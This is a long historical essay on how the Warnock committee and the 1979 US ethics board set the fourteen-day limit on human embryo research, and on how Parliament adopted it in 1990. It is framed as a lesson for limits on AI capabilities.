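# Limits set before they bind: the fourteen-day rule on embryo research and what it suggests for AI red lines

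## What is the fourteen-day rule, and what could laboratories do when it was written?

The fourteen-day rule forbids scientists to culture a human embryo (keep it alive and developing in a laboratory dish) for more than fourteen days after fertilisation. A US government advisory board proposed the limit in 1979, a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984, and the British Parliament enacted it in 1990. More than a dozen countries now have it in statute, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017). *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021) reports that scientists appear to respect it even where no law requires them to.

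When the two committees wrote, laboratories could keep a human embryo alive for roughly five to seven days, on the best evidence available, so the rule stopped no experiment that anyone could carry out. That changed in 2016, when two teams grew embryos to day twelve or thirteen, and scientists and ethicists have argued since then about whether to move the limit. More recently, AI developers and governments have set similar limits on capabilities that no AI system had at the time. The embryo rule has more than four decades of history, and its limit has been within reach for the last ten years.

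### The first two weeks of development

Fertilisation joins an egg and a sperm into a single cell. Over the next few days, that cell divides repeatedly to form a compact cluster called the morula. At the earliest stages, every cell can still give rise to any part of the embryo or to supporting tissues such as the placenta. By about day five, the cells have formed a hollow ball called the blastocyst. Its outer layer will form much of the placenta, and some of the cells in a small clump inside will form the body if the embryo develops that far.

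The embryo floats free at first, in the fallopian tube and then in the uterus. Around day six or seven it begins to implant, attaching to the lining of the uterus and burrowing in, according to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body. Implantation lasts until about day eleven or twelve, and embryo culture becomes difficult once it begins. Fertility clinics now routinely keep free-floating embryos in a suitable fluid for up to a week, but an implanting embryo interacts with the tissue around it, so a laboratory that wants to take it further has to find some substitute for the uterus.

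At about day fourteen or fifteen, a groove called the primitive streak appears in the layer of cells that will become the body. It gives the embryo an axis of symmetry and marks the start of gastrulation, in which a single layer of cells becomes three, each of which gives rise to different organs. Once the streak has appeared, the embryo can no longer split into identical twins.

The Warnock committee placed the neural groove, the first visible trace of the nervous system, at day seventeen, in a passage reproduced in the Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?* This account was more careful than the view, which people often hold, that the streak is the beginning of that system, and than Cavaliere's description of the streak as a precursor of the brain and spinal cord.

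Many embryos, in the body or outside it, do not survive to fourteen days. The American Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) included an estimate that 18 per cent of fertilised eggs die in the first week and a further 32 per cent in the second, or half in total before the rule would apply.

### Two reports and an Act

The American report arose from a restriction on federal funding. From 1975 the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (the "HEW" of the title) could not pay for research involving in vitro fertilisation, or IVF, until an ethics board had reviewed it. The department did not appoint a board until September 1977, so it could fund no such research for two years. In July 1978 Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England, and the department asked its new board to consider the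 whole subject. The board held eleven public hearings, received more than 2,000 pieces of correspondence and reported in May 1979.

It gave embryo research cautious support, with conditions. One was that nobody should keep an embryo alive in vitro for more than fourteen days after fertilisation, or past the end of implantation (summarised in Appleby and Bredenoord, 2018, *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*). Congress never wrote the condition into US law, though scientists there still use it as a guide, according to the Baker Institute (2022), a policy research centre in Texas.

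The British government set up its own inquiry in July 1982 and published the resulting Warnock Report on 18 July 1984, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1984). The inquiry recommended allowing research under licence up to the fourteenth day. It also recommended making it a crime to keep a live embryo in the laboratory "beyond fourteen days after fertilization", as quoted in *The beginning of becoming a human*.

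The British Warnock committee chose the same fourteen-day limit as the American board, but for a different biological reason. The board had linked the limit to the end of implantation. The committee linked it to the primitive streak, in good part because its members wanted a line they could defend. The two landmarks fall on different days. The committee's working papers, which Franklin examined after their release in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019), put the end of implantation at day eleven or twelve.

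For six years after the report, Britain had only voluntary regulation. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* then made it illegal to keep or use a human embryo without a licence, and listed things that no licence can authorise. The first is "keeping or using an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak". A later subsection treats the streak as having appeared no later than the end of the fourteen days beginning with the day the egg and sperm are mixed. Time in storage (in practice, a freezer) does not count.

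The limit is fourteen days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. If an embryo has no streak when the period ends, the law deems it to have one. The day the gametes are mixed counts as day one, so the period ends at the close of the thirteenth day after mixing. Since the streak usually appears on day fourteen or fifteen, the time limit should normally be reached before a streak is seen. "Fourteen-day rule" is therefore a fair description of practice, although the introduction to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017) points out that the law would more strictly be called a "primitive streak rule".

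The fourteen-day rule is about as bright as a bright line gets, meaning that anyone can easily tell whether someone has crossed it. Researchers count the days and look at the embryo for a primitive streak. Matthews and colleagues note that researchers can check for the streak repeatedly without disturbing the experiment.

Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* as Parliament first passed it, a person who kept an embryo past the limit faced up to ten years in prison, a fine, or both. The maximum prison term for keeping a younger embryo without a licence was two years. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, cannot make an exception even for an important experiment, and only Parliament can change the limit.

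### How long embryos lived in the laboratory

The usual account is that before 2016 scientists could keep human embryos alive for about seven days. Cavaliere and the Nuffield Council's 2017 collection both give that figure. Other sources give lower figures. Matthews and colleagues write that when the limit was set, culture beyond "five or six days" was technically impossible. Warnock recalled, in the Progress Educational Trust's *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule*, that embryos had lived no longer than five days in the laboratory until very recently.

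All of these people wrote or spoke more than thirty years after the Warnock Report, and Matthews and colleagues cite no experiment for their number. A footnote in the 1979 American report is better evidence because it dates from the time. In the main text, the Ethics Advisory Board listed the techniques of experimental embryology, most of them developed on animals, including the culture of early embryos "to and beyond the blastocyst stage". In the footnote, it added that nobody had yet reported culturing human embryos beyond the blastocyst in the scientific literature. The longest documented culture of a human embryo in 1979 was therefore around five or six days, perhaps a little more, since a blastocyst can survive for a while without developing further.

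The field was tiny. The board dated the first well-documented fertilisation of a human egg in the laboratory to 1970 and counted only seven more scientific reports of success since. In 1971 Patrick Steptoe, Robert Edwards and Jean Purdy, the British team behind Louise Brown's birth, published a short paper on human blastocysts grown in culture. Edwards and Steptoe needed 32 attempts at embryo transfer to produce four pregnancies. Few people had the eggs or the skill to find out how long an embryo would last in a dish, and few had a motive, because the aim of the work was to transfer embryos to a uterus.

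The board's footnote covers only 1979, and a field that had just produced its first births could have changed a lot in the five years before the Warnock committee reported. Some laboratory may have kept an embryo alive for a few days past the blastocyst stage by then. This evidence doesn't support an exact figure for 1984, whether five days or seven.

The Progress Educational Trust's *Human embryos grown in lab for 13 days* gives a longer figure, nine days, as the record before 2016, and adds that seven was far more common. But *Using human embryos in research*, an article in the *British Journal of Midwifery*, credits the nine-day culture to work by Carver and colleagues in 2003, almost two decades after the Warnock Report, so it is not evidence of what embryologists could do in 1984.

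Most likely, "about seven days" describes ordinary practice in the years before 2016, and writers have applied it to 1984, when the true figure was probably the same or slightly lower. On any of these numbers, the committee set its limit at two to three times the age that embryos then reached. Getting from day six to day fourteen also meant bringing an embryo through the period of implantation without a uterus, and nobody had a method for that. *The beginning of becoming a human* describes the two-week allowance as more than enough for the research that embryologists were then doing.

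The Warnock Report described certain developments as "well into the future" and beyond what the inquiry could predict. The midwifery article applies those words to the recent lengthening of embryo culture, which can make the committee look more confident about the technology than it was. The fuller passage, which the Nuffield Council's 2017 collection reproduces, concerns ectogenesis, the growing of a child entirely outside the body. Growing an embryo to day fifteen is a much nearer prospect. The American board already knew that scientists had grown animal embryos past the blastocyst stage, so the idea that human embryos might follow was not far-fetched.

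### When a limit binds, and what it means for one to last

A limit binds when it stops someone from doing something they could and would otherwise do. A speed limit of 200 miles an hour does not bind a driver whose car tops out at 110, or the owner of a racing car who would never drive that fast.

By this test the fourteen-day rule did not bind in 1984. Matthews and colleagues write that it "imposed no tangible restriction". Embryologists who accepted it promised not to do something they could not yet do. Such a promise can be sincere, but while nobody can break it, the fact that everyone keeps it is very weak evidence of what they will do later.

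Whether a limit binds depends on what people can do and want to do, so it can start to bind without any change to its wording. The fourteen-day rule binds a laboratory with an excellent culture system years before it binds one with ordinary equipment, and it never binds a laboratory with no interest in the third week of development. The rule may have an effect even earlier, if it discourages people from working on techniques that would be useful only after day fourteen. That effect is hard to detect because the evidence would be experiments that nobody tried.

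People who call the rule a success often mean that it has lasted, which could mean four different things. The simplest is that its text has survived. The British prohibition on keeping an embryo after the streak appears still has the same wording, and the limit is still fourteen days. Parliament has changed when the count starts. Under the amended section, *Activities governed by the Act*, it runs from the day on which the process of creating the embryo began, which also works for embryos made without mixing egg and sperm, such as clones.

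A law can stay unamended while everyone ignores it, so whether the rule was obeyed is a separate question from whether its text changed. A limit that nobody can reach is most likely to make its authors look more successful than they were when it is judged by obedience. A clean record between 1984 and 2016 is not evidence of restraint, because nobody is known to have been able to break the rule. Only the years since then can test whether scientists will stop when they could go on.

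A limit may survive after people have stopped believing the argument for it, out of habit or because replacing it would be too much trouble. The reasons for the fourteen-day rule were never entirely settled. The American board and the British committee both chose fourteen days but tied the number to different events in the embryo's development. Jonathan Montgomery, the lawyer who introduced the Nuffield Council's 2017 collection, writes that there has never been a consensus on why the primitive streak matters morally. If the rule rested on several reasons from the start, it can survive the loss of one, but it is also harder to tell when the rule no longer serves a purpose.

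The last respect is scope, meaning whether the limit still covers what its authors intended. New techniques can avoid a limit without breaking it. Biologists can now grow stem cells into structures that resemble parts of an early embryo. Matthews and colleagues explain that one of these structures could imitate gastrulation in less than fourteen days without ever forming a primitive streak. A researcher could therefore grow it to that stage and pass both tests in the 1990 Act.

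## Why did the committee choose a limit that nobody could reach?

The Warnock committee knew that embryologists would get better at keeping ordinary embryos alive, because its own staff said so in writing. It could hardly have guessed that biologists would one day grow embryo-like structures from stem cells. The staff's statements are in committee papers that Franklin, a sociologist at Cambridge, found in a government repository in Lancashire in January 2016, after a ten-year search. Franklin and a colleague, Martin Johnson, had already interviewed Warnock and the committee's secretary, a civil servant named Jenny Croft, in 2008.

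In an internal memo of October 1983, Croft wrote that Warnock could find nothing wrong with experiments on embryos at any stage, but recognised that public feeling was strong enough to require controls and probably a cut-off point. Warnock therefore needed a day that she could defend to other people, and Croft expected the choice to be the most contentious issue at the next meeting.

### The meetings of November and December 1983

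The committee had hoped to start discussing embryo experiments on 13 October, but surrogacy and sex selection took up the time. It spent the whole of its next meeting, on 9 November, on embryo experiments, and fifteen of the sixteen members attended.

Croft's staff set out the questions the committee had to settle in a document called Paper 57. Members had already agreed that the start of life was a matter of belief as much as science, so the questions were mostly practical. Should anyone be allowed to create embryos for research? Who would license the work? Where should the cut-off fall? The staff offered three possible cut-offs: day five or six, when implantation begins; day eleven or twelve, when it ends; and day fourteen.

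The earliest of these dates would have bound scientists almost at once, since embryos already lived about that long in the laboratory. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, reviewed the evidence that organisations sent to the committee (most of which the House of Commons Library has since mislaid) and found at least one supporter of this limit, the medical faculty at Glasgow, which wanted no research past the pre-implantation stage. The Lothian Health Board and the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh suggested 21 days, and the Home Office's chief inspector suggested 20. So the committee could have chosen a limit that stopped research almost immediately, or one even further out of reach than fourteen days.

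Paper 57 also warned about how people arrive at such limits. Supporters of research often proposed a cut-off point, the staff wrote, but they tended to base it on practicalities, such as how long anyone could keep an embryo alive, and not on a view that the embryo was different afterwards. That made the points somewhat arbitrary, because their rationale "could be overturned by a breakthrough in technology". This is the best evidence of foresight in the story, because the staff wrote it in 1983, before the breakthrough.

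Croft made the same point to Franklin and Johnson in 2008. If the committee had justified fourteen days by saying that embryos could not last any longer, she said, it would have lost its justification once "some clever person manages to keep them going for twenty-one". Her wording suggests that embryos could survive for fourteen days when the committee was working. The actual figure was about a week lower, but she was speaking 25 years later, and her reasoning applies to any number. If the committee had set the limit at seven days because embryos died then, the reason for the limit would have disappeared once someone kept a healthy embryo alive to day eight.

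The committee therefore needed a reason based on the embryo rather than the laboratory. Its staff offered one in Paper 59, written just before the November meeting. A two-page annex with a hand-drawn diagram described the stages of development after fertilisation. In it, the staff stressed that only a few of the early embryo's cells, all in a flat plate called the embryonic disc, give rise to the fetus and the child. They called these cells "the embryo proper". If the embryo proper is what deserves protection, research done before it can be told apart from its surroundings is easier to accept.

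This changed the definition members had agreed at their first meeting, when they used "embryo" for everything from fertilisation to the end of the eighth week. Franklin traces the narrower meaning to a clumsy sentence in brackets on the first page of Paper 57, apparently added in a hurry, which also mentions a "pre-embryonic period". The committee later dropped the idea of a "pre-embryo". According to the Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock report and the 14-day rule*, an account of a talk Warnock gave more than thirty years afterwards, members did so because the term could imply that the embryo was insignificant, or did not exist, before a certain point.

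The annex alone would have led to a limit earlier than fourteen days. The last four drawings in its diagram all show the embryonic disc forming, at about day eleven. The primitive streak, which forms on the disc a few days later, was a further argument.

Most of this embryology probably came from Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist and the committee's most senior scientist, though exactly how it reached the committee is uncertain. She wrote a discussion paper called "Where to Draw the Line?", which nobody has been able to find. Croft told Warnock in a briefing note that the paper already contained most of what there was to say on defining the limit, and that the staff had deliberately not proposed a line. In another document the staff wrote that McLaren had described all the developmental "landmarks" that anyone had proposed as a stopping point. Franklin thinks it highly probable that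 the annex drew on the missing paper, and an article that McLaren published under the same title in 1984 makes a very similar argument. But the handwriting on the diagram isn't McLaren's, and a civil servant who worked on the inquiry could not remember where the diagram came from. In 2018 Warnock recalled that McLaren's main contribution had been a talk to the committee in November 1982, a year before the paper.

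Members did not choose a number on 9 November, which Franklin treats as the day of the key decision. Two days later, Croft wrote to the Home Office that they had not decided on a cut-off point and that she thought it would be much earlier than 20 days. They settled on fourteen days on 8 December. According to the minutes, some members suggested this limit because they felt that scientists widely regarded it as reasonable. The minutes also record that by that day an embryo in the body would have finished implanting and the primitive streak would have just begun to form. The committee agreed on the wording "Not beyond the completion of the implantation stage or 14 days post fertilisation", with a reference to the streak as well.

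That wording closely matches the condition the American board set in 1979, which also paired fourteen days with the end of implantation. Hammond-Browning notes that the Medical Research Council, which funds much of Britain's medical science, and the British Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, had both recently published guidelines with a fourteen-day limit, and that several organisations had urged the committee to adopt it. It looks as though the committee adopted a number already in circulation and used McLaren's embryology to justify it, but the minutes are only a summary of the discussion and don't show which argument changed anyone's mind.

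The committee ended up with a limit that nobody could reach because its staff had steered it away from feasibility as a reason, and because the landmark it preferred happened to lie about a week beyond what embryologists could do. In the papers that Franklin quotes, nobody defends fourteen days by saying that no laboratory could get there. The distance was still convenient. In an earlier article that Hammond-Browning quotes, the bioethicist Sarah Chan calls it a "fortuitous intersection" that most useful research could be done before the stage at which the public's worries and the argument from individuality both suggested stopping.

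### Why count days?

The committee had found a landmark, but Warnock was firmly against making the landmark itself the limit. "It was no good having a developmental point," she told Franklin and Johnson, because another scientist would propose a different point and call it more important, or somebody would claim that a particular embryo was developing late. The committee "desperately needed" a limit that anyone could check by counting days on a calendar.

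Warnock had thought about law in this way from the start. In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* (1985), she wrote that moral opinion in a society may be confused and divided, but a law must be definite and apply to everyone, including people who reject its ethical basis. She saw no use in recommending something that Parliament would never pass or that nobody could enforce. The committee was just as frank about the purpose of the number. In a passage of the report that Hammond-Browning quotes, members agreed that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety".

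Chan (2018) argues in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* that having some limit, backed by political legitimacy and criminal penalties, mattered more to the success of British regulation than the exact day. That seems right, since a limit of twelve or sixteen days would have reassured members of the public who worried about secret experiments about as much.

The 1990 Act kept both the primitive streak and the fourteen-day count. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes the streak as a "potentially ambiguous biological term" and says the count gives it a more precise legal meaning. The count also covers Warnock's late developer, because a scientist cannot keep an embryo past fourteen days on the grounds that it is developing slowly. In an early comment on the Act, quoted by Hammond-Browning, Franklin went further and called the actual appearance of the streak "legally irrelevant".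 This overstates the point, because a streak that appeared early would still end the experiment.

Counting days works only if there is a day to count from, a weakness that Warnock does not mention. An embryo made by fertilisation has a starting day, but a structure that a biologist assembles from stem cells has no "day zero", as Chan points out, so the biologist cannot decide when to stop growing it by counting days.

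### Do the reasons lead to day fourteen?

Warnock spoke in 2008 of a "combined rationale" for the limit. The committee cited the primitive streak, the end of the period in which an embryo can split into twins, and the certainty that an embryo so young cannot feel pain. Three reasons for the same date make a stronger case than one only if each supports that date independently.

The primitive streak comes closest, though it is usually dated to day fourteen or fifteen rather than to a single day. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, a developmental biologist who has worked with embryos of about this age, said at a conference session reported by the Progress Educational Trust that she had not seen the streak start to form at day thirteen or fourteen. This sort of uncertainty is why Warnock didn't trust a developmental stage as a legal test. Relying on the streak also requires a further argument for why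 a groove in a sheet of cells should matter morally.

Twinning was supposed to supply that argument, and Croft remembered it as the one that won over most of the committee. She explained that until the streak appears, the disc may go on to form one streak, two or none, so nobody can tell whether there will be one individual, two or none. On this view there is no particular individual to protect until about day fourteen. But because the streak settles how many individuals there will be, twinning and the streak should not count as separate evidence for the date. Warnock also gave day fifteen as the last day on which twins can form, which taken strictly would have allowed scientists another day.

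Critics also attacked the reasoning behind the date. The philosopher John Harris objected in 1985 that an embryo has as much potential to become a person before the streak as after it. Hammond-Browning reports his view that the streak only makes clear how many potential people are present. A contributor to the Progress Educational Trust finds twinning an odd basis for such an important rule, since an embryo in a research laboratory will never become an individual.

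Harris's objection works against someone who thinks an embryo's value comes from its potential, but Warnock did not think that. In her 1985 article she argued that an egg, given the right conditions, is also a potential person, and that nobody mourns the loss of eggs. Her majority could consistently hold that individuality matters and potential does not. Three members of the committee rejected this view and dissented, opposing all embryo research because they thought it wrong to create something with the potential to become a person and then destroy it.

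Of the reasons for the limit, preventing pain explains the choice of day fourteen least well. The committee noted that the nervous system starts to develop at about day seventeen. To rule out any possibility of the embryo feeling anything, it set the limit by "subtracting a few days", a phrase Chan quotes from the report. Subtracting three days gives fourteen, but subtracting two would have given fifteen, and five would have given twelve. Embryology doesn't determine the size of the margin, and the committee seems to have chosen it to reach a number it already had.

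The starting point was also very cautious. An embryo that has just formed its neural groove is far from having a working brain, so a limit based only on the capacity for pain could have been much later than fourteen days.

The absence of pain was useful for reassuring the public, but it was not why Warnock wanted to stop at fourteen days. Robert Edwards, an IVF pioneer, held the utilitarian view that research was right if it benefited people and caused the embryos no pain. Warnock replied that destroying an embryo harms it whether or not it feels anything. She also asked what, on Edwards's view, would prevent a scientist from keeping embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which she thought nobody would find morally tolerable.

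Mary Warnock, who chaired the committee, said a year after the report that the limit came from a moral intuition. Permitting research at all was partly a utilitarian judgment, because the benefits were so great, but stopping it at fourteen days was "not utilitarian at all, but intuitive". She accepted that this might be sentimental and saw nothing wrong in that, since she thought morality depends on sentiment. She described the embryo before the limit as something of two or four or sixteen cells, with only a remote connection to any future baby. That description fits an embryo in its first few days, including the youngest ones scientists were working with in the early 1980s, but not a thirteen-day embryo, which is well past the blastocyst stage and, in the body, has finished implanting. Her intuition may have been about the youngest embryos, and the limit then extended it to older ones that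 nobody had ever seen alive in a dish.

Chan identifies a deeper problem with all of these reasons. They offer some assurance that there is no identifiable being to worry about before day fourteen, but they do not show that one exists afterwards. Warnock was aware of this. She told Franklin and Johnson that the committee never claimed the embryo was completely different after the limit, and had simply told the story of its development. The committee's reasons for permitting research up to day fourteen were not reasons for forbidding it on day sixteen. This hardly mattered in 1984, when the debate was about whether to permit any embryo research and there were no day-sixteen experiments to forbid.

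### How much of the later contest did the committee foresee?

The committee expected the technology to improve, probably faster than it did. In the talk reported by the Progress Educational Trust, Warnock said that members had never thought it would take more than thirty years for researchers to keep an embryo alive for thirteen days. Hindsight may have shaped her recollection, since researchers had done it by then. But her account fits the warning in Paper 57, and also Paper 59, in which the staff looked ahead to stem cell research, replacement organs, cloning and the growth of babies outside the body. People who had read those papers were unlikely to think that day fourteen would stay out of reach for good.

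Croft recalled that the committee's members accepted fourteen days as about as good a cut-off as any, and "always recognised that there were going to be arguments" over whether it was right. She said the justification for fourteen days was "a bit tortuous" because there isn't really a point at which the embryo becomes special.

The committee prepared in particular for the charge that scientists had stopped at a certain day only because they could go no further. Its reasons answer that charge well. An embryo forms its streak at the same age however long laboratories can keep embryos, so better culture methods don't change the biology behind the limit. The committee was much less ready for a scientist who accepts the biology and says that day fifteen is worth studying because of what happens then. Gastrulation, which the streak begins, is one of the most important events in development, and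 the limit stops research just as it starts. In the papers and minutes that Franklin quotes, nobody asks how the committee would answer such a scientist.

Franklin thinks the appeal to biology, which made agreement possible in the 1980s, is the weakest part of the settlement in the long run. In this reading, the agreement rested on three points: some research was worth allowing, it needed a limit, and the limit had to be clear, enforceable and true to society's moral sense. A limit can meet those conditions and still be arbitrary, and a later generation could move it by the same sort of public argument that produced it. Croft's and Warnock's interviews support this reading, at least for the two of them. But the committee gave the public a biological justification for the limit, so anyone defending it later would have to explain why the primitive streak should still stop an experiment that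 had become possible.

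## Did the limit cost anyone anything at the time?

As far as is known, the fourteen-day limit stopped no experiment that anyone could have done between 1984 and 1990. In those years embryologists risked losing permission to do any embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by more than three to one for a bill that would have ended it. The limit survived as part of a larger settlement that also introduced licences, inspectors and criminal penalties, and the people who disliked that settlement most came from outside science.

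### The letters and the dissents

Before it chose a limit, the committee knew that embryo research was unpopular. Its staff counted the letters received so far for the meeting of 9 November 1983. According to Franklin, 284 objected to experiments on embryos, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and eight supported IVF. People who write to a public inquiry are not a fair sample of the public, and anti-abortion campaigners had already taken up IVF regulation as a way to return to the issue of abortion. Organisations were much more evenly split. Hammond-Browning examined 97 of their submissions relevant to embryo research and found 33 in favour, 36 against and 28 with no clear position.

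Seven of the sixteen members dissented from the majority's recommendations on embryo research. Three wanted a complete ban. The other four objected to creating embryos specially for research but would have let scientists use embryos left over from IVF treatment. Norman St John-Stevas, a Conservative MP who opposed the research, overstated his support when he later told the Commons that all seven basically shared his view. In all, thirteen members could accept some research within the limit, and none dissented because fourteen days was too short.

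The limit offered very little to someone who thought, as the three did, that an embryo deserves protection from the moment of fertilisation. Scientists could still use and destroy a five-day embryo, and the embryos then alive in laboratories were about that age. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1984), Sir Bernard Braine, another Conservative MP, called the rule a new commandment: "On the 14th day, thou shalt kill." That was unkind to the committee, but it describes the rule fairly, since scientists must stop growing a research embryo when it reaches the limit and destroy it.

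Opponents received a promise that nobody would keep an embryo into its third week, even if someone learned how. They didn't think it was worth much. St John-Stevas predicted "endless pressure for its relaxation". Braine reminded MPs that on the day the report came out, Warnock herself had said on television that the fourteen-day rule might be changed.

### Powell's bill

In December 1984 Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP and former Conservative minister, introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, with sponsors from several parties. The bill would have made it a crime to create or possess an IVF embryo without authority from the Secretary of State, who could grant it only to enable a named woman to bear a child. Two doctors would apply on the woman's behalf, and Powell said that approval would be automatic. The bill would have stopped research on embryos while allowing IVF treatment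 to continue under these conditions.

In his speech, printed in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985), Powell asked MPs to assume that the research would produce beneficial knowledge and to decide that the moral objection still outweighed it. He thought the question of when a human being begins was unanswerable, and he started from the revulsion he had felt on reading the Warnock Report. Warnock similarly defended her limit as a moral intuition. She would have allowed research up to fourteen days, while Powell would have allowed none, which suggests that appealing to intuition could do little to settle their disagreement.

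On the day of the debate, 15 February 1985, St John-Stevas presented the last part of a petition against embryo research that had collected two million signatures in less than two months. The other side's petitions were tiny. Two from patients at Bourn Hall, an IVF clinic, had 22 and 29 signatures (Hansard, 1985). MPs gave the bill its second reading by 238 votes to 66. According to The Spectator's *Notes* (1985), this had probably destroyed any chance that the Warnock Report would become the basis of a comprehensive law.

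Jo Richardson, a Labour MP who opposed the bill, doubted that many of the two million knew what they were signing against. People she had talked to imagined technicians cutting up perfectly formed miniature babies. She preferred the evidence of the National Federation of Women's Institutes, which had debated the report in its county branches. The federation's members were almost all repelled by the idea of embryo research, but it "reluctantly" agreed that scientists should be able to do it under licence, up to the fourteenth day. This is the best evidence from the time that the committee's package won over people who disliked the research, though it can't show whether the licence or the day limit did more to persuade them.

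The bill failed because it ran out of time. A bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law against determined opposition unless the government gives it extra time, and this government would not. In a standard letter, *Reply from the Rt Hon Mrs Margaret Thatcher MP to Constituents* (1985), the prime minister said the government was neutral and MPs could vote according to conscience. Most of the Cabinet had abstained, according to The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985).

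On 7 June, Andrew Bowden, a supporter of the bill, had the first item of business and used it to propose unlimited time for the remaining stages. Before he could speak, other MPs began a debate about calling a by-election in Brecon and Radnor, which takes up more than 25,000 words in Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 7 June 1985* (1985). Bowden started speaking at 2.15 p.m., only fifteen minutes before contested business stops on a Friday, and the bill failed.

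The threat of a ban continued after the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill failed. In a motion in December 1988, another MP reminded the House of the majorities it had given the bill "in successive Sessions" (Hansard 1988).

The fourteen-day limit allowed all the work that MPs cited when they defended embryo research, which Powell's bill would have stopped. They talked about improving IVF, which then produced a baby from about one in ten transferred embryos, and about finding inherited disease before an embryo went into the womb. That work used embryos a few days old.

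### The votes of 1990

When the government finally introduced its own bill, it gave Parliament a choice between prohibiting embryo research and permitting it for a limited range of purposes. Both Houses had a free vote, in which the parties did not tell members how to vote. The House of Lords chose to permit research by 234 votes to 80 in February 1990, and the Commons did the same in April by 364 to 193.

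The swing came mostly from a rise in votes for research, which had gone up by almost 300 since Powell's bill, while votes against had fallen by only 45. Fewer than half of all MPs had voted on that Friday in 1985, so the earlier result probably made the House look more hostile to research than it was. A general election had also taken place between the two votes.

Drawing on the sociologist Michael Mulkay's history of the debate, Hammond-Browning attributes the change to scientists presenting a united front while religious groups became more divided. Mulkay also found that genetic disease, a minor theme in the early debates, was often the main subject of later speeches in favour of research. According to Franklin, Warnock and McLaren lobbied almost constantly throughout the six years.

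None of these explanations depends on the limit being fourteen days. MPs already knew about the committee's limit in 1985, when most of those who voted wanted a ban, so the limit alone can't have been enough to win Parliament's support for embryo research. A limit may still have been necessary, because the committee's staff had advised in 1983 that the public would accept embryo research only within "certain clearly defined limits", and it is hard to imagine Parliament passing a bill that had none.

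### Did anyone want longer than fourteen days?

Several medical and scientific bodies did. Besides the two Scottish bodies that had suggested 21 days to the committee and the Home Office inspector who had suggested 20, Michael Meacher, speaking from the Labour front bench in November 1984, listed others:

| Who proposed it | Limit | Reason, as Meacher gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists | 18 days | The brain and nerve cells begin to develop |
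| Medical Research Council | Two to three weeks | Similar to the college's |
| Others, whom he did not name | 30 days | The forebrain and eye develop, a sign that feeling may become possible |
| Council for Science and Society | Six weeks | A complex nervous system is in place, so the fetus could feel pain |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The Warnock Report gives the college's limit as seventeen days, and Meacher's figure for the Medical Research Council conflicts with the fourteen days in the council's own guidelines. There were also proposals for shorter limits, such as the end of implantation.

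The reasons for the longer limits were all based on when an embryo might begin to have a brain or feel something, and none involved an experiment that needed the extra days. Researchers could not yet reach either the college's limit or the committee's, so the college's members lost nothing practical when the committee chose the lower figure.

The clearest complaint in these debates that fourteen days was too short came from Braine, who opposed all embryo research. He argued that to study a condition such as Down's syndrome, scientists would first have to produce an affected embryo and then search for a cure. That would take far longer than two weeks, so he called the promised benefits nonsense. But he wrongly assumed that research was useful only if it could cure an embryo in the dish, when one of its aims was to detect the condition early.

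There is little sign that any scientist took up the complaint after the report came out. Embryologists may have been content with a limit that did not restrict their work, but their silence is only weak evidence of that. A ban could win a majority in the Commons at the time, and a scientist who publicly asked for day 21 would have helped Powell.

### Licences, inspectors and prison

The settlement as a whole did place a burden on researchers, because it included licensing. When the committee was appointed, no law in Britain dealt specifically with research on IVF embryos. Scientists followed professional guidelines instead. The Medical Research Council published its version in 1982, and the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists added theirs a year later. In 1985 the research council and the college set up a voluntary licensing authority, which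 visited clinics and reviewed research projects. Researchers therefore began to accept supervision well before Parliament required it.

The 1990 Act made supervision compulsory. A scientist now needed a licence for each research project, had to satisfy the new regulator that the work required human embryos, had to admit the regulator's inspectors, and could go to prison for working without permission. These requirements applied equally to one-day-old and thirteen-day-old embryos as soon as the Act came into force in 1991.

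The Act also restricted research to listed purposes: infertility, miscarriage, contraception, congenital disease and the detection of genetic faults before implantation. Parliament did not add knowledge of how embryos develop until 2001, so for ten years an embryologist who only wanted to understand the first week of life had to connect the project to a medical aim. Many could probably do so without much trouble, but unlike the fourteen-day limit, this requirement constrained work that was already possible.

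Some MPs objected to setting the limit in criminal law. In the November 1984 debate (Hansard, 1984), the Labour MP Leo Abse criticised "easy talk" of putting scientists under the threat of criminal law, and warned that Australia and the United States were already tempting them away. He wanted a mainly scientific committee to judge their projects. Meacher accepted licensing but doubted that Parliament should write an exact number of days into a statute, because statutes are hard to change and people might later decide that fourteen days was too early or too late. He would have given the licensing body power to control research within enforceable limits, with more flexibility than a criminal statute allows.

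Meacher's plan shows that Britain could have had licensing without a fixed day limit in law. It could also have had a day limit without licensing, roughly as it did under the professional guidelines. The burden of licences and inspections therefore came from the settlement as a whole rather than from the fourteen-day limit.

In practice the limit was harder to separate from the licensing system. An unchecked limit would not have reassured people who worried about what went on in laboratories, and checking it required someone to know who had embryos. Powell made a related point about his opponents' plans, that a law permitting research under licence would need a notification system and a ban on research by anyone without a licence. Scientists also benefited. Licensed projects were lawful, and Parliament had now voted clearly to allow such work, which made another bill like Powell's much less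 of a threat.

The fourteen-day limit therefore stopped embryologists in the 1980s from doing only what they could not yet do. The settlement as a whole did burden them, though much less than a ban would have. It was hardest on people who believed that embryos deserve protection from the moment of fertilisation. Parliament authorised the destruction of embryos for research, and the limit these people got in return spared no embryo then in existence.

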